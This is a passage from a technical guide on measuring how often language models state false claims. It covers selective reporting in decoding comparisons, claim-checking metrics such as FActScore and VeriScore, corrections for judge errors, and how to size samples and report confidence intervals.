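| Method | Reported score | Unreported score |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p | 52.01% (p = 0.05) | 50.14% (p = 0.01) |
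| Top-p | 50.07% (p = 0.9) | 50.43% (p = 0.98) |

In the reported scores, min-p leads top-p by 1.94 points. It still leads by 1.58 points when each method's higher score is compared, and by 0.07 when the lower scores are compared. The choice of scores therefore exaggerated the lead somewhat. The original paper gave no measure of uncertainty for these scores, so it is unclear whether the lead is more than chance.

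Nguyen and colleagues had also tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. That difference alone can make a method look better than the others. Suppose two methods' scores differ only by chance. If one is tested with ten settings and the other with one, the first has a 10 in 11 chance of getting the highest score. With twice as many settings, its chance is 2 in 3.

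To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues compared each method's best score after trying the same number of settings for each. They used maths problems and models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Min-p had no consistent lead. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

This is strong evidence against the claim that min-p is consistently better, but min-p may still help in particular conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues note a possible benefit at high temperatures, where all the methods do worse. None of these tests measured false statements in open-ended text. Still, they show that a comparison involving greedy or beam decoding needs equal tuning for every method and a report of every setting tried. Otherwise, researchers may have selected the winning result much as the developer selected the bridge text.

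### Few papers release all their outputs

Readers could check whether examples were chosen selectively if authors released all their models' outputs. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) examined 66 papers on text generation from three 2021 conferences and found that authors rarely did this.

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Released outputs on the test set | 2 of 65 |
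| Released outputs on the validation set, used during development | 1 of 66 |
| Released the ratings from a human evaluation | 1 of 48 |
| Analysed errors or showed failures | 15 of 66 |

The survey is five years old, and practice may have improved since. It also covered tasks such as translation and summarisation, not open-ended continuation, so it doesn't show how often papers on small base models release their outputs.

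Gehrmann and colleagues recommend releasing outputs because other researchers can then test new measures on them. Someone could use a better fact-checker to look for false statements in the outputs years later, even if the original model or software were no longer available. Size is rarely an obstacle, since a thousand texts of 256 tokens each take up about a megabyte.

### What to print beside an example

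A single example can show that a behaviour occurs under stated settings. The passage about Princess Margaret shows that a 1.4-billion-parameter model with delayed beam search can invent a marriage. It doesn't show how often the model invents marriages for other people, whether another decoding method would do so less often, or whether a newer model of the same size has the same fault. Answering those questions requires many outputs and a stated method of choosing them.

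A useful caption gives the reader enough information to reproduce the example and to judge how the author selected it:

- the exact model and checkpoint, its size, and whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model
- the full prompt, including any instructions or examples that came before the visible text
- the decoding method and all its settings, along with the software version
- the number of prompts, checkpoints and settings tried, and the number of outputs for each
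- the rule for choosing this output, and the set it came from
- any cuts or edits
- which statements the author checked, and which were false
- where to find the other outputs

For a greedy example from an invented experiment, the caption might read:

> This output comes from the final checkpoint of a base model with 350 million parameters. We used greedy decoding with a 100-token limit and no repetition penalty. We drew prompt 17 of 200 at random before reading any outputs. We generated one output per prompt and tried no other settings. We cut the text after the third sentence. The opening date is false, and we did not check the designer's name. The supplementary files contain the full prompt, the software version and all 200 outputs.

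## Checking whether the statements in an output are true

One look-up can show that the date in a printed example is false, but to measure how often a model's statements are false, researchers have to split many outputs into claims and check each one. The result depends partly on how they count repeated claims and claims that no source mentions.

### One output from start to finish

Suppose a small base model receives the title "Menai Suspension Bridge" and continues with this invented text:

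> Thomas Telford designed the bridge, which opened in 1836. It connects Anglesey with mainland Wales. A baker named John Price sold bread to the workmen. The bridge is very important. The bridge opened in 1836. Was the bridge of which the

The checker first splits the text into claims. The opening sentence contains a true claim, that Telford designed the bridge, and a false one about when it opened, which was in 1826. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such mixtures in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, so one label per sentence would lose a lot of information. The checker also replaces "it" with the name of the bridge, so that each claim makes sense alone.

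Next, the checker drops whatever isn't a claim. No evidence could settle whether the bridge is "very important", and the final fragment states nothing.

The checker then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each remaining claim. A language model used as a judge shouldn't rely on its memory. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge biographies written by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, it accepted 82% of the claims when it had no sources and 48% when it had Wikipedia passages. Human annotators accepted 42.5%.

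Finally, each claim gets a label:

| Claim | Times stated | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Telford designed the bridge | 1 | Supported |
| The bridge opened in 1836 | 3 | Refuted |
| The bridge connects Anglesey with mainland Wales | 1 | Supported |
| A baker named John Price sold bread to the workmen | 1 | Unverifiable |

If repeats count once and unverifiable claims don't count, one claim in three is false.

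### FActScore and its successors

FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced, is the share of claims that a chosen source supports. For an output y with a list of claims A_y:

f(y) = supported claims in A_y / all claims in A_y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it responded to. When people check the claims, those irrelevant to the prompt stay in the total but don't count as supported. Refuted and unverifiable claims both count as "not supported".

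Min and colleagues paid annotators to check biographies of 183 people, written by three systems, against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% by ChatGPT and 71.5% by PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Where two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 26 to 41 across the systems, and each biography cost about $4 to check.

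To save that cost, they built automatic versions in which one language model splits the text into claims and another judges each claim against passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how far the automatic scores were from the human ones, in percentage points. The last row is from *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which replaced the commercial models with open ones.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
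|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, with a second test based on word probabilities | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemma | 6.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but no single judge in the table achieves that for all three systems. Without human labels, someone testing a new model wouldn't know which judge to trust.

A judge can also get the total right while mislabelling many claims, if it wrongly accepts about as many as it wrongly rejects. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so they did not cancel out in the total.

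Automatic scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how often each one is wrong. Lage and Ostermann's scores for ten models correlated at 0.99 with the original scores but were much lower. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's fell from 25.1% to 16.2%.

FActScore works best on biographies, where almost every sentence states a fact. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed for more varied text. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and it keeps details such as dates and places attached to the event they describe. It uses up to three earlier sentences to identify what words like "it" refer to, then checks each claim against up to ten Google results.

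VeriScore also penalises outputs that say very little. It combines precision P, the supported share of claims, with a measure of how many supported claims S the output contains:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(S / K, 1)

K is usually the median number of claims per output among the models tested. The bridge text has two supported claims out of six, counting every repeat, so P is 0.33. If K is 10, R is 0.2 and the score is 0.25. The score is useful for comparing models but can't be converted into a false-claim rate.

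In 93% of Song and colleagues' comparisons, annotators preferred VeriScore's list of claims to the one from SAFE, an earlier method that also searches the web. When three people judged the same 50 claims against search results, all three agreed on 82% of them.

VeriFastScore, a later method summarised in *ElementCheck* (2026), uses one model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out that checking claims separately can miss errors in how they are combined. For example, a paragraph that merges Dick Hanley the American football coach with Dick Hanley the swimmer can get a FActScore of 100%, because each claim is true of one of the two men.

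### How the counting rule changes the false-claim rate

Depending on the counting rule, the labels for the bridge text give a false-claim rate of anywhere from 25% to 67%:

| Unverifiable claims | Each claim counted once | Every repeat counted |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1/3 = 33% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Counted in the total, but not as false | 1/4 = 25% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Counted as false | 2/4 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% |

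FActScore corresponds to the bottom right cell. The bottom row also fits the earlier definition of hallucination. The top row is better for measuring how often the model is wrong when a source can show whether a statement is true.

The choice of how to count unsettled claims can matter even more with real data. Song and colleagues' annotators found that search results supported 176 of 320 claims, contradicted only 9 and left 135 unsettled. The false-claim rate is 5% if the unsettled claims are left out and 45% if they count as false. Few sources state that something did not happen, so an invented detail is much more likely to be missing from the evidence than contradicted by it.

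A claim may be true even if the reference source doesn't contain it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia didn't support, all made by ChatGPT about little-known people, and searched the web for them. They found support for three.

**Repeated claims** raise the rate of false claims when the model repeats a false statement and lower it when the statement is true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, note that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Their method keeps only claims that don't imply one another and favours informative ones. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that removing duplicates this way changed FActScore by less than two percent in most set-ups. Small base models under greedy decoding repeat themselves far more, so the change could be larger for them.

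Ungrammatical text needs its own category. If fragments count as claims that aren't false, nonsense would lower a model's false-claim rate. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (Malon and Zhu, 2024) uses software to reject any sentence that lacks a subject or a verb. This would catch some fragments, but it would also reject "Opened in 1836", which contains a checkable date. A person should therefore look at rejected fragments before discarding them.

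Vague sentences can make a model look accurate, because they are hard to get wrong. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes". If the checker accepted "The bridge is very important" as a supported claim, the rate in the bottom right cell would fall from 67% to 57%.

**Empty outputs** have no false-claim rate, because they contain no claims to divide by. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, with five methods meant to improve its accuracy. One version gave such short answers that most contained no claims. Its precision on general instructions was 10% when outputs without claims scored zero and 78% when they were left out.

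The false-claim rate for a set of outputs also depends on whether you average the outputs' individual rates or pool their claims. If one output's only claim is false and one of another output's nine claims is false, the average rate is 56%, but the pooled rate is 20%. The rates differ because averaging gives every output equal weight, while pooling gives more weight to outputs with more claims.

### Open continuation and short-answer tests

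A short-answer test avoids most of these choices. It comes with a correct answer to every question, so a grader only has to compare each response with that answer. It also tests every model and decoding method on the same facts. In open continuation, the facts mentioned vary from one output to another, so a model may look more accurate because its output named a famous designer instead of giving a date.

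Tests that use only short answers can miss errors that appear in longer text. Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell over the course of a biography, and they warn that such tests may therefore be inadequate.

Instruction-tuned models may also decline a question but state similar facts freely in longer text. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues' untrained Llama model declined 81% and answered 3% correctly. When asked for biographies, it made an average of 27.6 claims in each, and VeriScore found support for 12.0 of them. Both tests used greedy decoding. They covered different facts, but the refusal rate on short questions doesn't show how much the model would assert in a biography.

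A model's score on a short-answer test depends on how the test counts refusals. For one of the retrained models, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18% to 22% because it declined more often, while the share of all questions it answered correctly stayed at about 3%.

An experimenter can use both kinds of test on a small base model. Prompts such as "The Menai Suspension Bridge opened in" test whether the model can supply facts the experimenter has chosen, and free continuations measure how often it produces false statements when the prompt doesn't require a particular fact.

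### Do automatic measures agree with people?

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared measures of hallucination across 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, from the OPT, Llama, OLMo, Phi and Gemma families. They used greedy decoding, beam search with a width of 3, unrestricted sampling, top-k sampling with k = 40 and top-p sampling with p = 0.95. They tested six types of measure:

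- overlap in wording with a reference answer or source text, as in ROUGE-L
- similarity in meaning, as in K-BERTScore, which compares the output with the source text
- UniEval, a set of trained evaluators for qualities such as factual consistency
- Q², which generates questions from the output and compares the answers with those in the source
- classifiers, including Critic, a model trained to spot unsupported dialogue, and a GPT-4 judge, which was actually the smaller GPT-4o mini
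- an ensemble that combined five of the other measures

To test agreement with people, they used labelled responses from two existing collections, Begin and HaluEval. The three Begin datasets contain dialogue by older models such as GPT-2, and the two HaluEval datasets contain dialogue and answers generated by ChatGPT. The table shows weighted F1, which accounts for both missed hallucinations and false alarms. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56.

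| Measure | Begin CMU | Begin TC | Begin WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| K-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
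| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The GPT-4 judge had the highest average and was the only measure that beat random guessing on every dataset, though it wasn't always the best. The ensemble had nearly the same average but did worse than chance on HaluEval dialogue.

Some of the good scores are misleading. On Begin CMU, the UniEval consistency measure labelled 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinations. Its accuracy was 83%, the same as GPT-4's, but only because 83% of the responses were hallucinations. The ensemble did the same on that dataset. Such a measure can't distinguish a good model from a bad one, because it would label almost all of the output from both as hallucinations.

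Most correlations between the measures were also weak, and on the Begin datasets the UniEval consistency scores had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts. The choice of measure could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about a model.

Kulkarni and colleagues then tested the 37 models on two datasets. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and wrote replies for FaithDial, where each reply should stick to a supplied text. Greedy decoding and beam search did better than random sampling on most measures. The exceptions were BERTScore and K-BERTScore on FaithDial, possibly because the two methods, being more predictable, produced repetitive replies.

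Larger models scored higher with the GPT-4 judge on both datasets, but the other measures did not improve steadily with size, and K-BERTScore sometimes got worse. Gemma models complicated the comparison because they often declined to answer. Refusals have little in common with the source text, so they scored poorly on K-BERTScore but well on GPT-4 and Critic.

Instruction-tuned models hallucinated less than base models, as measured by GPT-4 and Critic. Ivgi and colleagues found the opposite with lists of facts. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a tuned model is better at following a supplied text but may be more likely to fill a list.

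Nobody labelled the 37 models' outputs by hand, so the results for decoding and size depend on the automatic measures. None of the four collections tests open continuation. The study is strong evidence against trusting an unvalidated measure, but it supports greedy and beam decoding less strongly than the human evaluations described earlier do.

### Automated judges in 2026

Checking methods still make substantial errors. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore had extracted the claims from the outputs of the original Llama model and its five retrained versions. The two labellers agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. They also decided that 24 of the 300 weren't claims.

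Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore overstates how often a model is wrong, whereas ChatGPT's errors in the FActScore tests made models look too accurate.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. VeriScore rejected about 57% of the claims in the original Llama model's biographies. If the audit's percentages apply to them, 65% of the rejected claims and 3% of the accepted ones really were unsupported:

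0.57 × 0.65 + 0.43 × 0.03 ≈ 0.38

The unsupported share would then be about 38% instead of 57%. The audit covered other kinds of text and only a few hundred claims, so the true figure could be quite different.

When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. Splitting outputs into claims is also unstable. Two runs on the same outputs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the outputs. *EAVer* (2026) therefore scores a checker separately on how well it finds the claims that people identified and how well it labels them.

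### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the false-claim rate it reports. The correction comes from a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen for imperfect medical tests. The judge flags some false claims correctly and some true claims by mistake, so:

share flagged = catch rate × θ + false-alarm rate × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the actual false-claim rate, the catch rate is the share of false claims that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags. Solving for θ gives the form used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

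θ = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 50% of all claims, catches 80% of the false ones and clears 90% of the true ones. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so the corrected rate of false claims is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%. Among 1,000 claims, about 571 are false, and the judge flags 457 of them. It also flags 43 of the 429 true claims, for a total of 500, or 50% of all claims.

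Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the share of false claims at which a judge's two kinds of error cancel out. For this judge it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20), or one third. The uncorrected rate is too high if fewer than a third of the claims are false, and too low if more than a third are.

Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between decoding methods. If this judge flags 50% of the claims from one method and 40% from another, the corrected rates are 57% and 43%, so the corrected gap is 14 points instead of 10.

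The catch rate and false-alarm rate have to come from claims that people have labelled, and uncertainty in those rates adds to uncertainty in the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in this notation is:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + θ² × c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀] / (c − a)²

The judge flags a share f of n claims. To measure its catch rate c and false-alarm rate a, people label m₁ claims as false and m₀ as true. With 1,000 judged claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 57% false claims, with a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. Treating the judge as perfect would give an estimate of 50% and a misleadingly narrow interval of about 3 points either way.

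A weak judge makes the correction unstable. If it catches 55% of false claims but also flags 45% of true ones, the correction divides by the difference, which is only 0.10. A one-point change in the share flagged then moves the corrected rate by ten points. The checker that Massarelli and colleagues used, which missed most false sentences, would have a similar problem.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the judge was right about 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The paper then applied the same correction to the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the judge's error rates were the same across all of them.

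That assumption is risky for factual claims. A judge probably finds evidence more easily for famous people than for obscure ones, and beam search may produce vaguer claims than random sampling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels across models requires the judge to behave the same way on all of them. A careful comparison of decoding methods would therefore include human labels for some claims from each method. Even then, the correction can fix wrong labels but can't recover claims that the checker failed to extract.

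An alternative, PPI++, starts with the false-claim rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on the sample. It often gives a narrower interval. However, Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the full set, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

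### Screening by probability or agreement

A reader can use the model's own token probabilities to choose which claims to check first, without searching for evidence. The simplest score is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean token probability. Perplexity is high when the model assigned low probabilities, on average, to the tokens in its output.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, tested how well perplexity separates wrong answers from right ones when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answers commonsense questions with greedy decoding. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their best method, which measures how close the model came to choosing other tokens, reached 69%. Because perplexity averages over a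 whole sentence, it can also hide one uncertain date in a biography, as in the railway example.

Another approach is to generate several outputs and look for details that differ between them. Malon and Zhu do this as the model writes each sentence. They generate five versions of the next sentence, keep the one whose words appear most often in the others, and continue from there. In news summaries by a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, people found no error in 74.7% of sentences on one dataset, compared with 69.0% for beam search. On a second dataset, the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%.

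*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) turns each detail in an output into a question, such as "When did the Menai Suspension Bridge open?", and compares the model's answer with what it wrote. If the two match, a second test checks whether the model gave that answer a clearly higher probability than other tokens. On biographies written by GPT-3, this method was less accurate than SelfCheckGPT, which compares several complete outputs, but it needed fewer calls to a model.

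Random sampling can waste effort on duplicates. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30% to 50% of short answers from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model repeated an earlier one. They instead take the alternatives from beam search, which are all different, and weight them by probability:

uncertainty = Σ wᵢ × (1 − similarity of candidate i to the chosen answer)

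The weight wᵢ is the candidate's probability divided by the total for all the candidates in the beam. In the earlier example with 19 possible years, suppose the chosen year has a probability of 0.10 and the beam also keeps nine years with 0.05 each. The chosen year then has a weight of 0.10 / 0.55, or 0.18. If different years have a similarity of zero, the estimated uncertainty is 0.82. This is 0.08 below the exact value of 0.90 because the beam leaves out the other nine years. An estimate from ten random draws would typically be off by slightly more, about 0.09.

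Fadeeva and colleagues report that they detected wrong answers better with candidates from beam search than with random samples on six sets of questions. Those answers were at most 20 tokens long. But in a long continuation, the best candidates in a beam may differ by only a few words and share the same false claims.

All these methods miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model gives "London" a probability of 0.95 as the birthplace of someone it has no information about, perplexity is low and nearly every sample agrees. Agreement also means little at a very low temperature or under greedy decoding, where repeated runs match even if the model gave several answers similar probabilities.

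In an example from Min and colleagues, judges based on LLaMA accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. Comparing several outputs from the original model didn't help, and neither did giving the judges passages from Wikipedia. A second model may therefore repeat the first one's mistake if both learned the same association.

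In the same tests, comparing several outputs was worse at finding unsupported claims than flagging every claim. The F1 scores were 66.0 versus 71.4 for InstructGPT and 48.4 versus 58.3 for ChatGPT. Anyone who uses screening to save work should therefore also check a random sample of the claims that it didn't flag.

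## How many outputs to check, and how to report the error rate

Even when every label is correct, the false-claim rate in a sample of outputs can differ from the rate in the model's other outputs. The likely size of this difference depends mainly on the number of prompts and how the researcher chose them.

### Choosing the prompts

A model makes fewer errors about famous subjects than about obscure ones, so its false-claim rate depends on the prompts. The researcher therefore has to define a set of prompts that can be listed in full, which "prompts about bridges" cannot. For example, a researcher can list the opening sentences of all English Wikipedia articles about bridges, then have a program with a fixed seed draw 200 of them at random.

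These invented figures show how much the choice of prompts matters:

| Subject | Share of articles | Share of page views | False-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Fairly well known | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Obscure | 70% | 10% | 60% |

The average error rate is 53% if every article counts equally and 28% if articles are weighted by page views. The first figure suits someone who wants the model to write about every bridge on the list, while the second suits readers who look up famous bridges far more often than obscure ones. Drawing the same number of prompts from each group gives 40%, which matches neither use, so the researcher would need to weight the groups afterwards to estimate either rate.

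It is best to sort the prompts into groups by a measure such as page views before generating any text, and to report an error rate for each group. A researcher who sorts them afterwards could choose the cutoff between "well known" and "obscure" that makes the model look best.

Researchers can also use the 200 prompts to estimate two different error rates, one for those prompts and one for the whole list. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, between a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a researcher checks every claim in 200 greedy outputs, the rate for those prompts has no sampling error. Sampling error arises when the researcher uses them to estimate the rate for the whole list. NIST, the US standards agency, says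 in *New Report*, its summary of this work, that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

### Fixing the plan before reading any outputs

In the Menai bridge example, the false-claim rate ranged from 25% to 67% depending on the counting rule. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore choose which rate to report.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration, which means writing down and agreeing on the experiments before collecting data. For an audit of false claims, the plan should list the prompts, the decoding settings, the length limit, the rules for splitting and counting claims, and the comparisons to make. It should also fix the number of prompts, because someone who stops checking when the rate looks good tends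 to report too low a rate.

Researchers still need to try out their prompts and scoring rules, and should use separate prompts for this. As a starting point, the guidance suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, though it notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. These proportions suit tests that search for a model's best performance. An audit of one decoding method involves little tuning, so a few dozen practice prompts may be enough.

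### What a handful of outputs can show

The simplest audit counts whole outputs, treating an output as false if it contains at least one false claim. Suppose 20 random outputs contain no errors. If the real share of false outputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 14%, so 14% is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound after n outputs with no errors = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

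To show that fewer than 5% of outputs are false, a researcher needs 59 outputs in a row without an error. To show that fewer than 1% are, they need 299.

Finding five false outputs out of five is weaker evidence of a high error rate than it seems, because the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the rate starts at 0.025^(1/5), or about 48%. The model might therefore write as many true outputs as false ones. This interval is valid only if the five prompts were a random sample, not failures that a critic picked out.

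The usual textbook formula fails in both cases:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

If none or all of the outputs are false, the square root is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this formula on simulated data and found that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. They consider the exact interval valid but usually wider than necessary. For five false outputs out of five, the Wilson interval starts at 57% and the exact interval at 48%.

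### New prompts or repeated runs

Under greedy decoding or ordinary beam search, a prompt should produce the same text every time it is run. Twenty runs of one prompt therefore count as one output, and a researcher who needs more evidence has to test more prompts.

Under random sampling, repeated runs do add information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. With n prompts and K random draws for each:

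variance of the average = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

More draws shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6, which gives these 95% margins:

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Texts to check | Margin, in points |
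|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.9 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | ±9.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±13.9 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | ±4.9 |

For the same number of texts, using more prompts is better than generating more texts from each prompt. Generating several texts per prompt makes sense when new prompts are hard to obtain, or when the researcher wants to know how much the model's answers to the same prompt vary.

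The balance between the two kinds of variation depends on the task. In NIST's summary, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about a table of penguins and tests of logical validity. Compared with the logic tests, results on the penguin problems varied less within each question but more from question to question, so extra draws per question would help less with the penguin problems.

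Lowering the temperature doesn't make the estimate more precise. If Miller's questions have only two possible answers, greedy decoding gets each one either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one random draw per question. The greedy estimate also measures accuracy under greedy decoding rather than random sampling.

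### When greedy runs differ

In practice, the same prompt can produce different texts under greedy decoding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digit. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, which add up to different totals in a common 16-bit format depending on the order. When a model's top two tokens are nearly tied, a difference this small can change the text.

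Programs usually process several prompts together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), summarising Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that the calculation for a given batch often gives the same result when repeated, but a batch of a different size may add the numbers in a different order. Users of an online service can't control which other people's prompts are in the batch.

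Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on maths problems. They generated greedy answers to 256 questions one at a time and again in batches of 32. The two answers differed in at least one token for 53.8% of the questions, although only about 0.7% of the token choices changed. In a separate test of the model before this fine-tuning, none of 32,640 token choices changed at 32-bit precision, which needed roughly twice the memory and computation.

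A quick check can miss the problem. In another of their tests, the differences disappeared when every text was 512 tokens long but returned at 384 tokens for some batch sizes.

Greedy text can also depend on the software used to run the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched between two programs for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. This changed the greedy text on 39% to 55% of prompts for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Verma reran one of the models without changing anything, fewer than 1% of its texts changed. Storing and reusing calculations for text that several prompts share, a common way to save time, changed 30% to 52% of the texts.

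The text can change without the error rate changing. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of graphics processors and batch sizes. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation of greedy accuracy across these combinations was between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points at the less precise of two 16-bit formats, and at most about 0.2 points at 32-bit precision. On a much smaller set of competition problems, it reached 9 points for a model that writes long chains of reasoning.

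None of these studies counted false claims in open continuation. Names and dates may be especially prone to change in a small base model's output, because the top candidate tokens are likely to have nearly equal probabilities when the model has not stored the fact. Some of these changes would replace one wrong date with another, which would not affect the error rate.

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit precision for anyone who reports a single greedy run. In the temperature study described earlier, Grover ran greedy decoding once per problem and assumed that repeated runs would match perfectly, so the study could not have detected differences between runs. A second run with a different batch size would reveal them. The researcher should report the error rate for each run separately, because both runs use the same prompts and the second doesn't double the sample.

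### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher draws 200 prompts at random, generates one greedy output for each, and checks ten claims per output. Of the 2,000 claims, 900 are false, which is 45%. If all the claims were independent, the 95% margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 2,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

But, as described earlier, false claims tend to occur together, so the ten claims in an output aren't independent. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for groups like this, where m is the number of claims per output and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same output:

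corrected margin = uncorrected margin × √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is √3.7, or 1.92, and the margin becomes 4.2 points. The interval is then 41% to 49% instead of 43% to 47%. The 2,000 claims give as much information as about 540 independent ones.

The value of 0.3 is assumed but plausible. Miller calculated the corrected and uncorrected margins for MGSM, a test with 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The corrected margin was 1.88 times the uncorrected one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the corrected margin was three times the uncorrected one.

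The researcher doesn't need to estimate ρ. When every output has the same number of claims, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 outputs' false shares divided by √200. In this audit the standard deviation would be about 0.30, which again gives a margin of 4.2 points. The researcher can also resample whole outputs many times and measure how much the rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent with questions that each have several paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

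Because claims in the same output overlap in what they reveal, checking more of them adds little. With the same rate and correlation, the margins would be:

| Prompts | Claims checked per output | Total claims | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±4.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | ±4.0 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | ±3.2 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | ±3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | ±2.5 |

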